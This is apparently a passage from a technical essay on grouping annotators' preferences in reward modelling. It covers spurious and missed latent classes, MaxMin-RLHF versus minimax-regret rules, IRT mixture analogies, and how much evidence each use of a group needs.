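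Artifact groups can do harm when conditions change. In the earlier example of code and personal questions, two false classes appeared because everyone wanted detailed answers about code and brief ones about their lives. Those classes predicted well as long as people kept to their usual topics. If a programmer starts asking mostly personal questions, the model will still predict a preference for detail and be wrong 88% of the time. Testing on held-out answers with the old mix of topics wouldn't reveal the problem, so the developer should also test on topics that each class rarely asks about.

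### Summarising variety

A developer who can offer only a few versions of a system needs a few typical preferences to design them around. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) presents a method that clusters users with coherent preferences while learning the reward models. The paper checks how compact and well separated the clusters are, and compares them with several alternatives, including random groups of equal size. This is a reasonable way to test a summary of users' preferences. Like clothing sizes, such a summary can be useful even if people don't fall into distinct types.

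Readers may mistake the boundaries between groups for real divisions. Polis is a platform where participants vote on statements and the software sorts them into opinion groups. According to *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, the software considers only two to five groups, so its selection step can't return a single group. When the study recomputed the groups, their number rose in 33 conversations and fell in 9. If an organiser announces that the public has split into two camps, the split may therefore be a result of the software's settings.

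Suppose 65 of 100 people support a proposal, and support varies gradually with their general attitude to regulation. An algorithm splits them into a group of 70 with 80% support and a group of 30 with 30% support. This is a fair description of the range of opinion. But if the organisers then require a majority in every group, the smaller group can block the proposal, which it couldn't have done if the algorithm had been able to return one group.

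### Protecting the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF gives groups this kind of standing by training the model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. Mukherjee and colleagues write the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_u] - \kappa\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \Big\},$$

where $\pi$ is the trained model, $r_u$ is the reward function of group $u$, and the last term is a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The number $\kappa$ sets the size of the penalty.

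Suppose every prompt has a better and a worse reply, and the original model gives each half the time. All annotators prefer the better reply. Careful annotators pick it 88% of the time, which implies a reward difference of 2, while hurried annotators pick it 60%, which implies a difference of 0.4. A Bradley–Terry mixture puts the hurried annotators in their own class, and the developer treats that class as a minority with its own values. The table sets $\kappa$ to 1 and measures each class's reward relative to the original model's average.

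| Trained model | Gives the better reply | Score for careful class | Score for hurried class | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly trained | 60% | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Fully trained | 88% | 0.43 | −0.18 | −0.18 |

The max–min rule selects the lightly trained model, and no other amount of training gives a higher minimum. As a result, everybody, including the supposed minority, gets their preferred reply less often. The size of the false class makes no difference, so the result would be the same if it contained 1% of annotators.

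The result depends on where the developer puts the zero of each reward function, which Bradley–Terry data can't determine. If both classes gave the better reply a reward of zero, the careful class would have the lower score and the rule would select the fully trained model. Mukherjee and colleagues state as a lemma that the worst-off group is the one whose rewards spread probability most evenly over the possible responses. The lemma can't be true in general, because adding a constant to a group's rewards changes its score but not that spread. But it is true in the table, and inconsistent answers produce nearly equal rewards.

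The same estimates could also come from people who care only slightly about the difference between the replies. The rule would then protect them from model changes they hardly value, which is closer to its purpose. As with other differences in consistency, the choices alone don't show which interpretation is right.

One possible remedy is to measure how far each group's outcome falls short of the best it could have had, called its regret, and to minimise the largest regret. In the example, this gives a model that produces the better reply 76% of the time, so the false class still has an effect, but a smaller one.

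Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, use a small prediction problem to show how minimising the worst error differs from minimising the worst regret. One population always produces the value 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The same guess, either 0.3 or 0.6, must be used for both. The largest average squared error is 0.29 for the guess of 0.3 and 0.26 for the guess of 0.6, so a rule that minimises the worst error picks 0.6. Most of that error is unavoidable noise in the second population. Regret is the error beyond that of the better guess for each population. The largest regret is 0.03 for 0.3 and 0.21 for 0.6, so a regret rule picks 0.3, which is closer to the two true averages overall.

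*Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) similarly warns that minimising the worst loss can fail badly when some groups have very noisy labels. In *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, Nietert and Kuhn (2026) study shifts between training and test data instead of groups. They prove that worst-case rules have much more regret than necessary in some problems, though these rules do well when the shift is very small.

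Regret rules can also choose badly. In another example from Agarwal and Zhang, one model has errors of 0.5 and 0.9 on two populations, and another has errors of just over 0.5 and 0.4. The second looks clearly preferable, but the regret rule chooses the first. This is because a third model has no error on the first population and an error of 1 on the second, so the regrets of the other two on the first population are 0.5 and slightly more than 0.5, and the rule chooses based on this tiny difference. We therefore still need to find out whether a class is real, even if we change the rule.

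### Missing a group that exists

Overlooking real groups can do as much damage as believing in false ones. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson et al., 2023) simulated two annotators who compared coffees at different temperatures. One liked iced coffee and gave 40% of the answers, and the other liked hot coffee and gave 60%. The data didn't record who gave which answer. A model that assumed a single annotator learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator liked.

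This happened because lukewarm coffee wins many comparisons. The person who likes iced coffee prefers lukewarm to hot, and the person who likes hot coffee prefers lukewarm to iced. In the simulation's settings, a coffee at any temperature between the two favourites would beat a randomly chosen coffee roughly 70% to 78% of the time, so the single reward function gives all these temperatures similar scores.

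Dumoulin and colleagues found the same effect in a language model. They simulated one annotator who liked sentences of up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) and one who liked sentences of 30 to 50. After training on the pooled choices, the model produced medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator's preferred model did. When they simulated a single annotator who liked both short and long sentences, the trained model correctly produced both. A single reward function could represent a preference for both lengths, so the error came from pooling two annotators.

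A mixture with two components recovered both coffee drinkers' preferences without a record of who gave each answer. But the researchers had to supply the number of components, and the same approach failed on the language model. Both experiments used simulated annotators with sharply opposed preferences, so they show how bad the result can be when a model misses a group, but not how often that happens.

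A model that is too flexible can also hide a group. *A Note on the Presence of Spurious Pseudo-Guessing Parameters* (Raykov and Marcoulides, 2020) simulated test answers from two classes, each following a two-parameter model, which has no guessing. A three-parameter model fitted to both classes together still estimated substantial guessing on a question. For annotators, this could happen if a religious community making up 20% of the pool labelled a blasphemous text harmful, however lenient its members were about other texts. Even among the most lenient annotators, about 20% would then label it harmful. A three-parameter model could treat those labels as random clicks, and a developer might discard them as careless.

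Two different classes can even look like a single Rasch population when combined. Suppose two communities are equally large and all texts have a difficulty of 0. In one community, labels depend strongly on people's general concern for privacy when a text is about a private citizen ($\alpha = 2$) and weakly when it is about a celebrity ($\alpha = 0.5$). In the other, the two values are swapped.

| Annotators with high concern ($\theta = 1$) | Label private-citizen texts | Label celebrity texts |
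|---|---|---|
| First community | 88% | 62% |
| Second community | 62% | 88% |
| Both together | 75% | 75% |

In the combined data, all the texts discriminate equally well, as the Rasch model assumes, although they don't within either community. Some evidence of the communities remains, because among annotators with the same level of concern, those who label one private-citizen text are slightly more likely to label another. But that correlation never exceeds about 0.13, so a small study could easily miss it.

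Good overall fit is weak evidence against groups. In *The Accuracy of Computerized Adaptive Testing in Heterogeneous Populations*, a model with one continuous factor fitted answers to 36 health questions almost perfectly, with a comparative fit index of 1.000 (the maximum is 1). A mixture model then found three classes. In one class, 68% of people took medication, compared with 84% and 86% in the others. But the classes may not be real, since a single scale of health could produce the same differences.

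*Mixture Random-Effect IRT Models for Controlling Extreme Response Style on Rating Scales* tested the effect of ignoring real classes in simulations with 2,000 people and 40 four-point questions. The classes differed in how readily people used the ends of the scale. A model that included the classes assigned 89% of people correctly, compared with 69% for one that ignored them. Part of the gap may come from the method of assignment. For the model without classes, the researchers put people in the normal group unless their response style differed significantly from normal, so anyone with an uncertain estimate counted as normal.

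If a developer misses a group, the model can favour the majority over the minority. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer reply A by 2 and 20% prefer reply B by 2. A single reward function, with the same penalty as before, produces a model that gives B only 27% of the time. A max–min rule with the correct two groups would give B half the time, and a personalised model could give each person their preferred reply 88% of the time.

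Even when a model finds a small group, there may be too little data to estimate that group's reward well. In Mukherjee and colleagues' experiment with film reviews, a minority with 1% of the data had an average score of 0.59 when each group had a separate reward model. Sharing information between the groups raised this to 0.69, compared with 0.81 when the true rewards were known. On mathematics problems, however, separate models did better than sharing once the minority supplied 15% of the data.

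### Useful groups, real groups or continuous differences

Some researchers accept groups as a practical tool. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, for example, uses them as a compromise between one reward model per user and one for everybody. For this purpose, a clustered model has to predict better than other models that use similar resources, but its clusters don't have to be communities.

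Others want evidence before they act on a group. Bauer and Curran, for example, accepted that a wrong model can predict well, but not that it explains. Ghafouri and colleagues apply a similar standard to individuals, arguing that developers should check whether annotators have stable preferences before personalising a model to them. They consider the objection that a richer noise model could absorb unstable answers, and reply that developers should discard or give less weight to answers with no opinion behind them, but improve the question if its wording created the preference. However, a developer who waits for evidence still has to train the model on something, usually a single average reward that favours the majority.

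A third approach avoids groups by modelling people individually. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives each person their own weights, drawn from a population distribution that may be continuous, and infers a new person's reward from a few examples. Dumoulin and colleagues also suggest replacing their discrete classes with a continuous variable, but had not tried it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* treats latent user types as one option among several. Others include rewards with several dimensions and questions chosen to locate a user's preferences quickly. However, Liu and colleagues consider it an open question when these personal rewards can be identified from sparse and conflicting comparisons.

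*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) offers some evidence for finer distinctions, from research on how people learn about each other's altruism. A model with a nearly continuous range of altruism had a negative log-likelihood of 5,811 (lower is better), compared with 14,640 for one that only distinguished good people from evil ones. But the paper notes that the better model used a fine grid of values, so the comparison is mainly about how finely each model divides altruism. Two types were too few, but a larger number might have done almost as well.

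Continuous models are attractive for prediction, but they don't settle who should have standing. Applying a max–min rule to individuals instead of groups would make it even more sensitive to noise. If 500 annotators each have a 73% chance of picking the better reply in each of 20 comparisons, about one of them will pick it eight times or fewer by chance. That person's apparent preference for worse replies could then decide the outcome. Protecting the worst-off 10% would be more stable, but someone would have to choose the 10% cutoff, which again draws a boundary through a continuous range.

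### How much evidence each use needs

Let $q$ be the probability that a group is real, $F$ the cost of acting on it if it is false, and $M$ the cost of ignoring it if it is real. Acting has the lower expected cost when

$$q > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

An optional setting for brief replies does little harm if the group it was meant for is an artifact, because people who don't want the setting can ignore it. If missing a real group would be four times as bad as adding an unneeded setting, a 20% chance that the group exists is enough to justify adding it. An artifact matters more when a developer gives the supposed group a veto over replies that everyone receives. If giving a veto to a group that doesn't exist would be four times as bad as missing a real group, the developer should be more than 80% sure that the group exists before granting the veto.

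| Use | Main cost of a false group | Main cost of a missed group | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting answers | Predictions fail when topics or conditions change | Some people get predictions suited to the average person | Better predictions than a good model without groups, including on unfamiliar topics |
| Summarising variety | Readers see camps where opinion varies by degree | A minority view disappears into the average | Similar descriptions with other numbers of groups, and a comparison with a continuous model |
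| Giving a group standing | Noise or an arbitrary boundary changes everyone's outcome | People with different needs get no protection | Reversed preferences that last, and agreement with outside measures |

The stakes can matter more than the type of use. Suppose annotators who have had eating disorders seem to form a small group that finds certain diet advice dangerous. If ignoring a real danger would be 19 times as bad as being too cautious, the developer should act on a 5% chance that the danger is real, even though this gives the group considerable influence over what everyone sees. Waiting for the group to pass all six tests would be a mistake. The developer could restrict the advice for now, then recruit more people with the same experience and ask them again in a later session.
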